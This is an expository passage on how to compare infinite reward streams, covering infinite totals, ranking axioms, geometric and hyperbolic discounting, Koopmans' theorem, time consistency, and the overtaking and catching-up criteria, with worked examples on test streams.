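# How to compare infinite streams of reward over time

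## Reward streams and why infinite totals fail to rank them

A reward stream is an endless sequence of numbers, one for each time step, that records how good each step is. Economists use reward streams to compare policies that affect every later generation, and engineers use them to decide how a system with no fixed stopping date should act. Both need to tell which of two streams is better. Adding up the rewards works for finite sequences, but most endless streams have infinite totals, and two streams with infinite totals get the same score even if one is better.

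Suppose an agent will act forever and must choose one of three reward streams. The constant stream gives 1 at every step, (1,1,1,…). The front-loaded stream gives 100 at the first step and nothing afterwards, (100,0,0,…). The growing stream gives 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, (1,2,3,…). The constant stream's running total (the sum of the rewards so far) doesn't match the front-loaded stream's until step 100, but after that its lead grows without limit. The growing stream's total passes 100 at step 14, and its total at any step is small compared with the rewards still to come. A fourth stream, the alternating one, (1,0,1,0,…), is useful because its rewards never settle on one value.

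If the agent knows its last step, addition settles the matter:

| Stream | Total after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Front-loaded | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Growing | 55 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| Alternating | 5 | 50 | 500 |

The order depends heavily on when the streams end (the front-loaded stream goes from best to worst), but each column still ranks them, sometimes with a tie.

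An infinite stream has no last step, so it has no final running total to compare. The constant stream (1,1,1,…) has a running total that grows past every bound, so its sum is +∞. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that (2,2,2,…) also sums to +∞, although it is better at every step. Removing the first reward from the constant stream gives (0,1,1,…), which still sums to +∞. Of the four test streams, only the front-loaded one has a finite total, so comparing sums ranks it last and the other three equal. Some streams have no total at all. For example, the running totals of (1,−1,1,−1,…) alternate between 1 and 0 and never approach a single value.

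Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*, a set of lecture notes on decision problems, complains that too many courses of action score +∞ for the score to help anyone choose. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey objected to giving later generations less weight, yet he used a discount rate in some of his own calculations. He did so because many feasible paths reached the same infinite total, according to Lauwers (2014) in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, observe that if the future contains infinite value, many ethical theories seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

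A stream of twos is clearly better than a stream of ones, but comparing their totals doesn't show this because both are infinite. The main alternatives use more of the information in the streams by discounting later rewards, comparing running totals, comparing long-run averages, or letting the discount rate shrink towards zero.

### What the numbers stand for

The mathematics is the same whatever the rewards measure. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, interprets them either as payouts of a single good to one consumer who lives for ever or as the welfare of successive generations. In the second case, each number usually represents a generation's average well-being, and Lauwers assumes a constant population and ignores how each generation distributes its resources. In Van Roy's examples, a program playing Tetris might earn a reward for each row it clears,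 and a queueing system might lose one unit for every customer left waiting.

Money is a poor stand-in for reward, for two reasons. First, it earns interest. At 5 per cent, 100 pounds today becomes 105 in a year, so someone who takes 100 now over 103 next year may care about both years equally. The choice is not evidence of pure time preference, which means giving a reward less weight only because it comes later. Second, an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has more. Van Roy describes an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset, a risky one and spending. If reward is the amount spent, the best plan risks dire poverty later. More sensible plans are optimal when reward is a concave function of spending, meaning that each extra pound spent adds less reward than the one before.

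Rewards can differ greatly from the spending that produces them. If reward is the square root of spending, the reward stream (1,2,3,…) requires spending of (1,4,9,…). Reward streams already include such corrections, so a reward of 2 is twice as good as a reward of 1 at the same step. How to compare rewards at different steps is still an open question.

### Properties a ranking might have

Most of the theory consists of stating properties, or axioms, that a good ranking should have and working out which rankings have them. Five axioms come up repeatedly, and *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) discusses all of them.

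Under the Pareto principle, one stream is better than another if it is at least as good at every step and better at one or more. So (2,1,1,1,…) is better than (1,1,1,1,…), but comparing their totals doesn't show this because both are infinite.

Time neutrality requires that swapping the rewards of any two steps leave a stream equally good, so (100,0,0,…) and (0,100,0,…) tie. This condition is also called finite anonymity, because when the steps are generations, it makes no difference which generation gets which reward. It applies only to finitely many swaps. Turning (1,0,1,0,…) into (0,1,0,1,…) takes infinitely many, so time neutrality does not require those two streams to tie.

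A ranking is stationary if putting the same reward at the start of two streams never changes which is better. If (1,1,1,…) beats (100,0,0,…), then (5,1,1,1,…) must beat (5,100,0,0,…). The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this a basic condition in 1960. Lauwers explains it as the passage of time having no effect on preferences, so if two streams begin with the same rewards, one can drop those rewards and compare the rest as if they started now.

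Additivity means that adding the same stream to two others doesn't change how they rank. Adding (1,1,1,…) to the constant and front-loaded streams gives (2,2,2,…) and (101,1,1,…), which must rank the same way as the originals. Only the step-by-step difference between two streams then matters, which is convenient because that difference may have a finite sum even when neither stream does.

Finally, a complete ranking compares every pair of streams, so it has to place (1,0,1,0,…) above, below or level with (0,1,0,1,…). An incomplete ranking may leave the pair unranked, which is different from a tie. A slight improvement to one of two tied streams makes it the better one, but two unranked streams may well stay unranked after such an improvement.

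Together, the Pareto principle and time neutrality can rank some of these streams. The growing stream is never worse than the constant stream, and the constant stream is never worse than the alternating one, so Pareto puts those three in order. To compare the growing stream with the front-loaded one, we can swap the growing stream's rewards at steps 1 and 100. The result, (100,2,3,…,99,1,101,…), is equally good by time neutrality. It matches the front-loaded stream at the first step and exceeds it at all the others, so the growing stream is better. Lauwers calls this method the Suppes-Sen grading principle, which ranks one stream at least as high as another if finitely many swaps can make it at least as good at every step.

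The method cannot rank the constant stream against the front-loaded one. Wherever one moves the 100, it exceeds the 1 in the same position, while the zeros around it are less than the 1s in theirs. The method cannot rank the alternating stream against the front-loaded one for the same reason. Most of the disagreement between criteria is about pairs like these, where one stream has a large but finite total and the other gives small rewards forever. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, a survey of the field, traces most of its impossibility results to a tension between the Pareto principle and anonymity.

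### Decisions that produce streams

In practice an agent chooses actions, which lead to reward streams. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Suppose an orchard is either standing or felled. While it stands, the owner can harvest it, which pays 1 and leaves it standing, or fell it, which pays 100 and leaves it felled. A felled orchard pays 0 for ever, whatever the owner does. Always harvesting produces the constant stream, and felling at the first step produces the front-loaded one. Both policies are stationary, since the action depends only on the state. "Harvest ten times, then fell" is not stationary, because the owner treats the same standing orchard differently at step 11. (A stationary policy has nothing to do with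 the stationarity of a ranking, in spite of the shared word.)

Chance can affect which state comes next. If a storm flattens the standing orchard after any given step with probability 1 per cent, always harvesting gives expected rewards of 1, 0.99, about 0.98, and so on. Jonsson evaluates a policy by this stream of expected rewards, so choosing between policies again means ranking streams. Here the expected rewards add up to exactly 100, so harvesting ties with felling at once, whereas without storms the total from harvesting is infinite.

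### Limits, upper limits and lower limits

Nearly every criterion for endless streams relies on limits. A sequence has a limit L if, for any margin above zero, however small, every term from some step on is within that margin of L. For the alternating stream, the mean reward over the first n steps is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on as n increases. The limit of these means is 1/2, and from step 50 on, every mean is within 0.01 of it.

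The rewards of the alternating stream have no limit because they keep alternating between 1 and 0, but they have an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit of 0. The upper limit is the highest value that a sequence keeps returning to, or getting arbitrarily close to, however far out one looks. The lower limit is the lowest such value. Changing any finite number of terms at the start affects neither, and when the two are equal, their common value is the limit.

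Jonsson gives a small decision problem in which the distinction matters. One action leads to the stream (2,0,2,0,…) and the other to (c,2,0,2,0,…), where c is an adjustable reward. When c is 1, the first stream's lead in running totals alternates 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The lead has an upper limit of 1 and a lower limit of −1, so neither stream gets ahead for good. A rule that requires a lasting lead therefore leaves this pair unranked.

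### Whether any real future is infinite

The objection that comparing infinite streams is pointless, because no real future is infinite, is right for some problems. Van Roy's concert promoter, for example, can add up revenue until the night of the concert, when unsold tickets become worthless.

Knowing that a reward stream will end in the distant future helps less than it seems to. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, quote the economist Geir Asheim's illustration that, with 500 million habitable years left on Earth, potential future people outnumber the living by about 10 million to 1. They stress that such numbers are large but finite, yet they still use an infinite model. They build it as a limit of longer and longer finite models so that the finite results carry over. On this view, the infinite stream approximates a very long one whose end nobody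 can date.

Uncertainty about the end causes more serious trouble. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the future never ends, the expected total of the constant stream (each possible total weighted by its probability) is infinite. Ord notes that the expected total can be infinite even if the future is certain to end. Suppose the risk of ending is 1/2 after the first step, 1/3 after the second, 1/4 after the third, and so on. The chance of reaching step n is then 1/n, which shrinks to zero, so the end is certain to come. But the expected number of steps is the sum of those chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

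A constant, known risk of stopping gives a finite expected duration. At 1 per cent a year it is 100 years, and Van Roy shows that such a risk is equivalent to discounting. If the risk is constant but its size is unknown, the expected duration can be infinite. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 per cent with probability 1/2, 0.5 per cent with probability 1/4, 0.25 per cent with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected durations are 100, 200, 400 years and so on, so each case adds 50 years to the average, and because there are infinitely many cases, the average is infinite. Ord gets the same result for a risk equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum.

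To explain why people discount short delays so steeply, Sozou used an exponential distribution over the possible risks. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the resulting chance of surviving to year t as 1/(1+kt), where k is a constant. The sum of these chances over all years is also infinite. Each year that passes without an end makes a low risk more probable, so the expected risk keeps falling even though the true risk never changes. Ord (2023) uses the same reasoning in *The Lindy Effect* to explain why things that have already lasted a long time tend to last longer still.

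The argument works only if rates close to zero are given enough probability. For someone who is sure that the yearly risk is at least 0.1 per cent, the expected duration is at most 1,000 years, and the constant stream and the stream of twos both have finite expected totals. Without such a minimum, both expected totals can again be infinite, even for someone who is certain that the world will end.

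## Discounting later rewards

Discounting makes an endless total finite by giving each reward less weight the later it comes. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted sum is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

so the reward at step t has weight γᵗ⁻¹. When γ is 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and a reward of 10 at step 3 adds 8.1. If no reward is larger than some ceiling B, the sum is at most B/(1−γ). Every stream of limited rewards therefore gets a finite score, and comparing scores ranks every pair. Economists often state a discount rate ρ instead of a factor, where γ = 1/(1+ρ), so a rate of 5 per cent is a factor of about 0.952.

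The formula comes from "A Note on Measurement of Utility", an article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) explains that Samuelson had a different purpose, which was to measure how much satisfaction people get from extra income. People's choices between goods at one moment show which goods they prefer, but not by how much. So he imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spends it over a period to maximise discounted satisfaction, earning interest on whatever is left. An observer who knew the interest rate and the discount rate could then use the person's pattern of spending to work out how much satisfaction each level of spending gives.

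*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports that Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum, and that he denied the sum had any connection with welfare. But economists soon used it both to describe people's behaviour and to evaluate public policy. Frederick and his co-authors attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

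### The test streams

Let V be the discounted sum of the constant stream (1,1,1,…). The rewards after the first form the same stream delayed by one step, so they are worth γV. Therefore V = 1 + γV, which gives V = 1/(1−γ).

The growing stream (1,2,3,…) is the sum of constant streams of 1s starting at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. These are worth 1/(1−γ), γ/(1−γ), γ²/(1−γ) and so on, which add up to 1/(1−γ)². The alternating stream (1,0,1,0,…) gives a reward of 1 every two steps, so it is worth 1/(1−γ²). The front-loaded stream (100,0,0,…) is worth 100 whatever γ is.

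| Stream | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Front-loaded | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Growing | 4 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alternating | 1.3 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 50.3 | 500.3 |

Below γ = 0.9, the front-loaded stream is worth the most of the four. Between 0.9 and 0.99, only the growing stream is worth more. Above 0.99 the constant stream is also worth more, and from about 0.995 so is the alternating stream. The order now depends on γ, rather than on when the last step comes, as it did when the streams had a known last step, and we can't tell from the streams which γ to use.

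Discounting satisfies the Pareto principle because every step has some weight. The stream of twos is worth 2/(1−γ), twice as much as the constant stream. But discounting violates time neutrality. At γ = 0.9, moving the 100 from step 1 to step 2 lowers its value to 90, and (0,1,0,1,…) is worth 4.7 while (1,0,1,0,…) is worth 5.3.

### How much of the future counts

Suppose an agent can choose between a single reward of 1 now and an endless stream that pays 1 at every step after M empty steps. With discount factor γ, the stream is worth γᴹ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, it would be worth 10 if it started immediately, and each empty step reduces that value by 10%. The stream is worth 1.09 after 21 empty steps and 0.98 after 22, so the single reward is worth more once M reaches 22. At γ = 0.99, the stream would be worth 100 if it started immediately, and each empty step reduces that value by only 1%, so the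 single reward is worth more once M reaches 459.

For any discount factor γ below 1, a long enough delay makes an endless stream of 1s worth less than a single reward of 1 today. Raising γ lengthens the delay required.

The effective horizon is another measure of how far ahead a discounting agent looks. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines it as the smallest number of steps after which at most half of the total weight remains. With discount factor γ, this is the smallest whole number h for which γʰ is at most 1/2.

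| γ | Effective horizon | Single reward wins from M = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 6,905 |

An agent with a short horizon can fail at a task that needs a longer one. In Hutter's example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. He adds that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one, so no single γ is high enough for every task.

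The same γ also discounts later rewards at very different rates depending on the length of a step. If a step is a year and γ is 0.99, the endless stream is worth more than the single reward even when it starts four centuries from now. If a step is a day, the single reward is worth more if the stream starts more than about 15 months from now, and a reward one year away has only 2.6 per cent of its full weight. To keep the same discount rate when switching from yearly to monthly steps, γ must change from 0.9 to about 0.991.

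### Why the weights are powers of one number

The weights could have fallen in other ways, for example as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Samuelson assumed a constant rate for simplicity, while Tjalling Koopmans looked for conditions on a ranking that would lead to it. Koopmans (1960) proved in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* that, at least for broad classes of streams, a few simple conditions imply impatience, a preference for having better things sooner. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* compares his method with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on risk. They derived expected utility from preferences between lotteries, and Koopmans derived the discounted sum from preferences between whole streams.

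His streams list consumption, such as the amount of food at each step. The function u that converts consumption into reward comes out of the proof together with the weights. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a tidier version of the theorem, which rests on these conditions:

- The ranking is complete, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
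- It is continuous, so a tiny change in consumption never makes the ranking jump. Bleichrodt and his co-authors need this only for streams that are constant from some step on.
- It is sensitive to the first step, so there is at least one case in which changing only the first step makes a stream better or worse.
- The first two steps are separable from the rest. If (3,5) followed by some stream is better than (4,3) followed by the same stream, this stays true whatever the common stream is.
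- It is stationary, so putting the same first step in front of two streams doesn't change which is better.
- Each stream is exactly as good as some constant stream, and the very distant future has little influence. If a stream is better than a constant one, it stays better when the constant one replaces everything after a late enough step.

The proof first shows that the score of a stream must be a sum with one term per step. Separability covers steps 1 and 2. By stationarity, putting the same step in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking, so separability also covers steps 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. Stationarity also makes the ranking of everything from step 2 onwards independent of step 1. These groups of steps overlap, and William Gorman proved in 1968 that overlapping groups of this kind make every group of steps separable. Streams can therefore be ranked by the score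 V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, where xₜ is consumption at step t.

Stationarity links the functions V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, which could otherwise be unrelated. Under stationarity, putting the same first step in front of two streams does not change how they rank. It does move every other step one place later, so V₂ now scores what V₁ scored before, V₃ scores what V₂ scored, and so on. Two sums that give the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point, so a single multiplier γ must turn V₁ into V₂, V₂ into V₃ and so on. If we write u for V₁, the score is u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + ….

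Suppose a reward of 9 at step 1 is exactly as good as 10 at step 2. Then step 2 has weight 0.9. Putting a zero in front of both streams gives 9 at step 2 and 10 at step 3, which must also be equally good, so step 3 has weight 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding another zero gives step 4 a weight of 0.729. The weight of step 2 therefore determines the weight of every later step.

### Where impatience enters

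So far γ could be any positive number. Bleichrodt and his co-authors use constant streams to rule out values of 1 or more. Let R be the score of a stream that gives reward u at every step. Removing its first step leaves the same stream, so R = u + γR.

If γ were 1, this equation would make u zero for every level of consumption, and the first step could never matter. If γ were 2, R would equal −u, so a permanent reward of 2 would score −2, lower than the −1 for a permanent reward of 1. Bleichrodt and his co-authors compare this to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. The condition on the distant future excludes such cases, so γ must be below 1.

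Someone who wants to weigh all steps equally should question whether the constant stream has a finite score R. Compare (1,0,0,…) with (0,ε,ε,…), where ε is a tiny positive reward. With equal weights, the running total of the second stream eventually passes 1 however small ε is, so the second stream seems better. But the first stream is better when ε is zero, so the ranking jumps there, which continuity forbids. A discount factor γ removes the jump, because (0,ε,ε,…) is then worth εγ/(1−γ), which falls below 1 when ε is small enough.

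HET Website attributes the result mostly to sensitivity, which it explains as a ban on ignoring one generation's loss because infinitely many others gain. Sensitivity alone can't produce the result, because a ranking by running totals is also sensitive to a change at step 1, yet it weighs all steps equally. Continuity prevents a tiny permanent gain from outweighing any present loss, however large. Whether a ranking should prevent this is partly an ethical question, which the theorem does not settle.

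HET Website also argues informally that a difference at step 2 must count for less than one at step 1. If two streams differ by 1 at the first step and we put the same reward in front of both, they now agree for one step before they differ, so they are "less different" than before. Koopmans and two co-authors called this property time perspective in 1964. The argument is a weak one for discounting, because anyone who gives all steps equal weight will say that the difference is still 1.

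### What the axioms leave out

In his original theorem, Koopmans wanted to rank every possible stream. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that rewards must then have a ceiling, which he did not foresee. Without a ceiling, some stream has a reward of 1/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, so each step adds 1 to the discounted sum and the sum is infinite. Every stream with an infinite sum would rank above every stream with a finite sum. But slightly improving a finite-sum stream leaves its sum finite, and slightly worsening an infinite-sum stream leaves its sum infinite. The scores would therefore fall into two groups with no boundary value between them, which is impossible if they fill an unbroken interval, as Koopmans assumed.

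The original theory therefore excludes the growing stream. Bleichrodt and his co-authors include it by ranking only streams whose discounted sum is finite. The growing stream meets this condition for every γ below 1, but a stream that grows by a fixed percentage each period can grow too fast to meet it for a given γ.

Frederick and colleagues object that separability makes tonight's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant independent of where one ate last night. Koopmans himself admitted that he could not claim the assumption was very realistic. Comparing streams of rewards avoids part of the problem, because the reward for tonight's Italian meal can be lower if last night's meal was also Italian. But separability still rules out preferences about the pattern of the rewards themselves, such as preferring a steady life to one of highs and lows when both have the same discounted sum.

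### The survival reading

Discounting can represent the chance that the agent won't survive to receive later rewards, rather than a preference about time. Suppose that after each step the agent survives to the next with probability γ, and that otherwise all rewards stop. The agent reaches step t with probability γᵗ⁻¹, so the expected reward at that step is γᵗ⁻¹rₜ. Adding these up gives the discounted sum, which is therefore the expected value of the undiscounted total.

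Van Roy derives the same result by averaging over possible lifespans. If γ = 0.5 and the stream is (4, 2, 0, 0, …), the agent has a 1/2 chance of lasting only one step and collecting 4, and a 1/2 chance of lasting longer and collecting 6. The average is 5, which is also the discounted sum, 4 + 0.5 × 2. The average lifespan is 1/(1−γ), so it is 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

This explains why the constant and front-loaded streams tie at γ = 0.99, just as harvesting and felling tied in the orchard with a 1 per cent storm risk. The growing stream's expected total is 10,000, almost twice its total of 5,050 over exactly 100 steps, because the rare long lives yield very large rewards.

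Expected totals ignore how widely the possible totals vary. At γ = 0.99, the agent with the constant stream has a 63 per cent chance of collecting less than 100, yet its expected total is the same as if it were guaranteed 100. An agent that cares about this variation needs a different objective, because no choice of γ will make it cautious about the total.

If γ represents the probability that the rewards continue for another period, it has to be estimated. If a storm has a 1 per cent chance of destroying an orchard each year, its owner should use γ = 0.99 even if next year matters as much as this one. An owner who also gives each year 2 per cent less weight than the year before, merely because it comes later, should use 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97.

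The argument holds only if the risk is constant, known and outside the agent's control. If the owner can plant a windbreak that halves the risk of storm damage, a single γ can't represent both choices. The risk then belongs in the model of what happens next, where planting the windbreak changes the probability that the orchard survives.

### Changing one's mind

An agent that ranks streams today will face many of the same choices later. *Collective intertemporal choice* (2015) defines time consistency as the requirement that a plan that is optimal at one date remain optimal at all later dates. The definition assumes that the agent learns nothing unexpected in the meantime. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced inconsistency to weighting rewards by how far away they are rather than by their date.

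Hyperbolic weights are the standard example. In their simplest form, a reward has weight 1/(1+delay), so the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Suppose an agent with these weights can have 10 at once or 15 a step later. The 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 7.5, so it takes the 10. Now postpone both rewards by ten steps. The 10 is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the 15 is worth 15/12, or 1.25. The agent now plans to wait for the 15. If it applies the same weights again as time passes, its preference changes back:

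| Steps until the 10 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15, one step later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

The reversal happens because an extra step of delay matters less when the rewards are far away. Going from no delay to one step cuts the weight in half, while going from ten steps to eleven cuts it by only a twelfth. Waiting for the reward of 15 is worthwhile when the extra step leaves more than two thirds of the weight.

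Under geometric discounting, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 15 that arrives one step after a reward of 10 is worth more both when the choice is immediate (13.5 to 10) and when it is ten steps away (4.7 to 3.5). At γ = 0.6, the 10 is worth more both times. The ranking doesn't depend on when the rewards are evaluated because each period removes the same proportion of their value, which *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* gives as the special feature of geometric weights. Samuelson noticed this in 1937, and Fievet quotes his remark that a person who always discounts from the current moment will spend exactly as planned at the start.

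As Frederick and his co-authors note, an agent can prefer 10 now to 15 next step and, on the same day, prefer 15 in eleven steps to 10 in ten. It changes its mind only if, ten steps later, it uses the same weights counted from the new present. Similarly, geometric weights guarantee consistency only if γ stays the same. An agent that uses γ = 0.9 today and 0.6 tomorrow will plan today to wait for the 15, but tomorrow it will take the 10.

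Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. Hutter describes an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes, worth 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, 3/4 at step 4 and so on. Suppose the agent always gives equal weight to the current step and the next one and ignores everything later. At every step, waiting once more would bring a slightly larger reward, so it waits and never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects it at step 4, where the reward's discounted value peaks at about 0.55, and still prefers to do so when step 4 arrives.

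Strotz considered two ways for an inconsistent agent to cope. One is to bind itself in advance. Ten steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent would give up as much as 0.34 of immediate reward to lock in the 15, because it values the 15 at 1.25 and the 10 at 0.91. If it can't bind itself, it can predict its later choices and choose the best plan that it will actually follow. In this case it should plan on receiving the 10.

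Hyperbolic weights fit many experiments on people better than geometric weights do, but they work poorly for infinite streams. With weight 1/(1+delay), the constant stream is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so the original problem returns. Weights that fall faster, such as 1/(1+delay)², give the constant stream a finite value but still produce preference reversals.

Inconsistency can also arise in a group whose members are all consistent. Suppose one member has γ = 0.5, another has γ = 0.9, and the group uses the average of their weights. One step of delay then has weight 0.7, so the group prefers 10 now to 14 next step, by 10 to 9.8. If both rewards are ten steps further away, the impatient member's weights are almost zero, so the average depends almost entirely on the patient member's weights, and the group prefers the 14, by 2.2 to 1.7. If it averages afresh at each date, it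 will reverse that decision by the time the 10 is available immediately. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency from time invariance, which means that preferences stay the same when the decision and the rewards all move by the same amount of time. The two properties coincide for a single geometric discounter, but this group can't have both. It is time consistent if it keeps its original weights on each date, and time invariant if it averages afresh.

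### Weights tied to dates

Geometric discounting is the only consistent kind if the weights depend on delay alone, a condition some authors leave out. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* contrasts these relative weights with absolute ones, which belong to particular dates. With absolute weights, the agent can choose the best stream once, without needing to revise the choice later.

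Hutter studies agents of this kind. Each step has a fixed weight, and at step k the agent adds up the weighted rewards from that step on. Hutter divides this sum by the total remaining weight, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order. Past steps drop out of the sum, but the remaining steps keep the same weights relative to each other, so the passage of time gives the agent no reason to change its plan. Geometric weights are the case in which the two approaches agree, because moving the starting point multiplies every weight by the same number.

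One of Hutter's examples gives step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from step k onwards cancel to leave a total of 1/k. By step 2k the remaining total has halved to 1/(2k), so the effective horizon at step k is k steps. The agent looks about 10 steps ahead at step 10 and about 1,000 at step 1,000. Hutter suggests that people are somewhat similar, since someone aged k rarely plans for more than the next k years.

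In the earlier choice between 10 and 15, this agent takes the 10 if the rewards come at steps 1 and 2, because they are worth 10/2 = 5 and 15/6 = 2.5. If they come at steps 11 and 12, they are worth 10/132 and 15/156, or about 0.076 and 0.096, so it plans to take the 15. The hyperbolic agent made the same two choices, but this agent's weights are still 1/132 and 1/156 when step 11 arrives, so it waits for the 15 as planned. It keeps to its plan even though it violates stationarity, since delaying both rewards by ten steps changes which is better.

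An unknown survival risk also leads to hyperbolic weights. Suppose the chance at the start of surviving to year t is 1/(1+t). Surviving is evidence that the risk is low, so someone who has lasted ten years has a chance of 11/(11+d) of surviving d more, rather than 1/(1+d). Offered 10 now or 15 next year, they value the 15 at 15 × 11/12 = 13.75 and wait, as they planned ten years earlier. They would reverse their plan only if they ignored the evidence from their survival and used 1/(1+d) again.

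Date-based weights also have drawbacks. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the growing stream is worth 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite, although every geometric discount factor below 1 gives it a finite value. Hutter likes such weights because they don't require a fixed time scale, as γ does, but someone still has to choose which step counts as the first. Suppose two people each own an orchard like the earlier one, without storms, and must choose between harvesting for 1 per step and felling for 100. An owner who starts counting today values felling at 100 × 1/2 = 50 and harvesting for ever at 1, and so fells the trees. An owner who started counting 99 steps ago is now at step 100, and values felling at 100/10,100, or about 0.0099, and harvesting for ever at 0.01, and so keeps harvesting.

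## Comparing running totals without discounting

Every discounting rule needs a choice of weights, and the two orchard owners reached opposite decisions only because they started counting at different dates. We can avoid this choice by giving every step the same weight. The streams still have infinite totals, but we can compare two of them by the gap between their running totals. The constant stream (1,1,1,…) has running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and (0,1,1,…) has 0, 1, 2 and so on. The gap is 1 at every step, so the constant stream is better by 1.

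The table gives this gap for several pairs of streams, and the step from which the better stream stays ahead.

| Better stream | Worse stream | Lead after T steps | Ahead from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Constant | T(T−1)/2 | 2 |
| Growing | Front-loaded | T(T+1)/2 − 100 | 14 |
| Constant | Alternating | about T/2 | 2 |
| Constant | Front-loaded | T − 100 | 101 |
| Alternating | Front-loaded | about T/2 − 100 | 201 |
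| (2,2,2,…) | Constant | T | 1 |
| Constant | (0,1,1,…) | 1 | 1 |

The growing stream therefore comes first, followed by the constant, alternating and front-loaded streams. Discounting gives the same order when γ is above about 0.995, but comparing running totals doesn't require choosing a γ.

Three of the properties introduced earlier imply that the constant stream (1,1,1,…) is better than (100,0,0,…). By time neutrality, (1,0,0,…) is as good as (0,1,0,…). By additivity, they remain equally good if we add 99 to the first step of both, so (100,0,0,…) is as good as (99,1,0,…). Repeating this moves one unit at a time to a later step, until the stream is a hundred 1s followed by zeros. By the Pareto principle, the constant stream is better than that. Anyone who ranks (100,0,0,…) above the constant stream must therefore give up one of the three properties, and someone who discounts gives up time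 neutrality.

The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proposed a cautious criterion in 2007. One stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high at some step and none of its rewards after that step is lower. Jonsson and Voorneveld explain that every ranking with the three properties must agree with this criterion. It ranks all four test streams, but it can't compare (3,0,3,0,…) with the constant stream, because each has the higher reward at infinitely many steps. The first stream's lead in running totals is 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3 and so on, which is always positive and grows without limit. To rank this pair, a criterion has to let later gains and losses offset each other.

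### Overtaking and catching up

The overtaking criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, does this. Stream x is at least as good as stream y if there is some step T₀ such that

(x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (x_T − y_T) ≥ 0 for every T ≥ T₀.

From step T₀ on, x's running total is never lower than y's. If the reverse is not also true, x is better than y.

David Gale's 1967 catching-up criterion is slightly looser. It requires only that the lower limit of x's lead be at least zero, so x may stay behind for ever as long as its deficit tends to zero.

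The two criteria disagree about (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and the same stream one step later, (0, 1/2, 1/4, …). The first stream's running total is ahead by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. It is always ahead, so the first stream is better under overtaking. But the lead shrinks toward zero, so the two streams tie under catching-up. Both streams add up to 1, and catching-up always agrees with ordinary addition when the totals are finite.

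Catching-up can also rank pairs that overtaking can't. Compare (1/2, 0, 3/8, 0, 3/32, …) with (0, 3/4, 0, 3/16, 0, …). Apart from the opening 1/2, each positive reward is four times the next one in its stream. Both streams also total 1, and the first one's lead is 1/2, −1/4, 1/8, −1/16 and so on. Neither stream stays ahead, so overtaking leaves them unranked. Catching-up ranks them as equal because the lead approaches zero.

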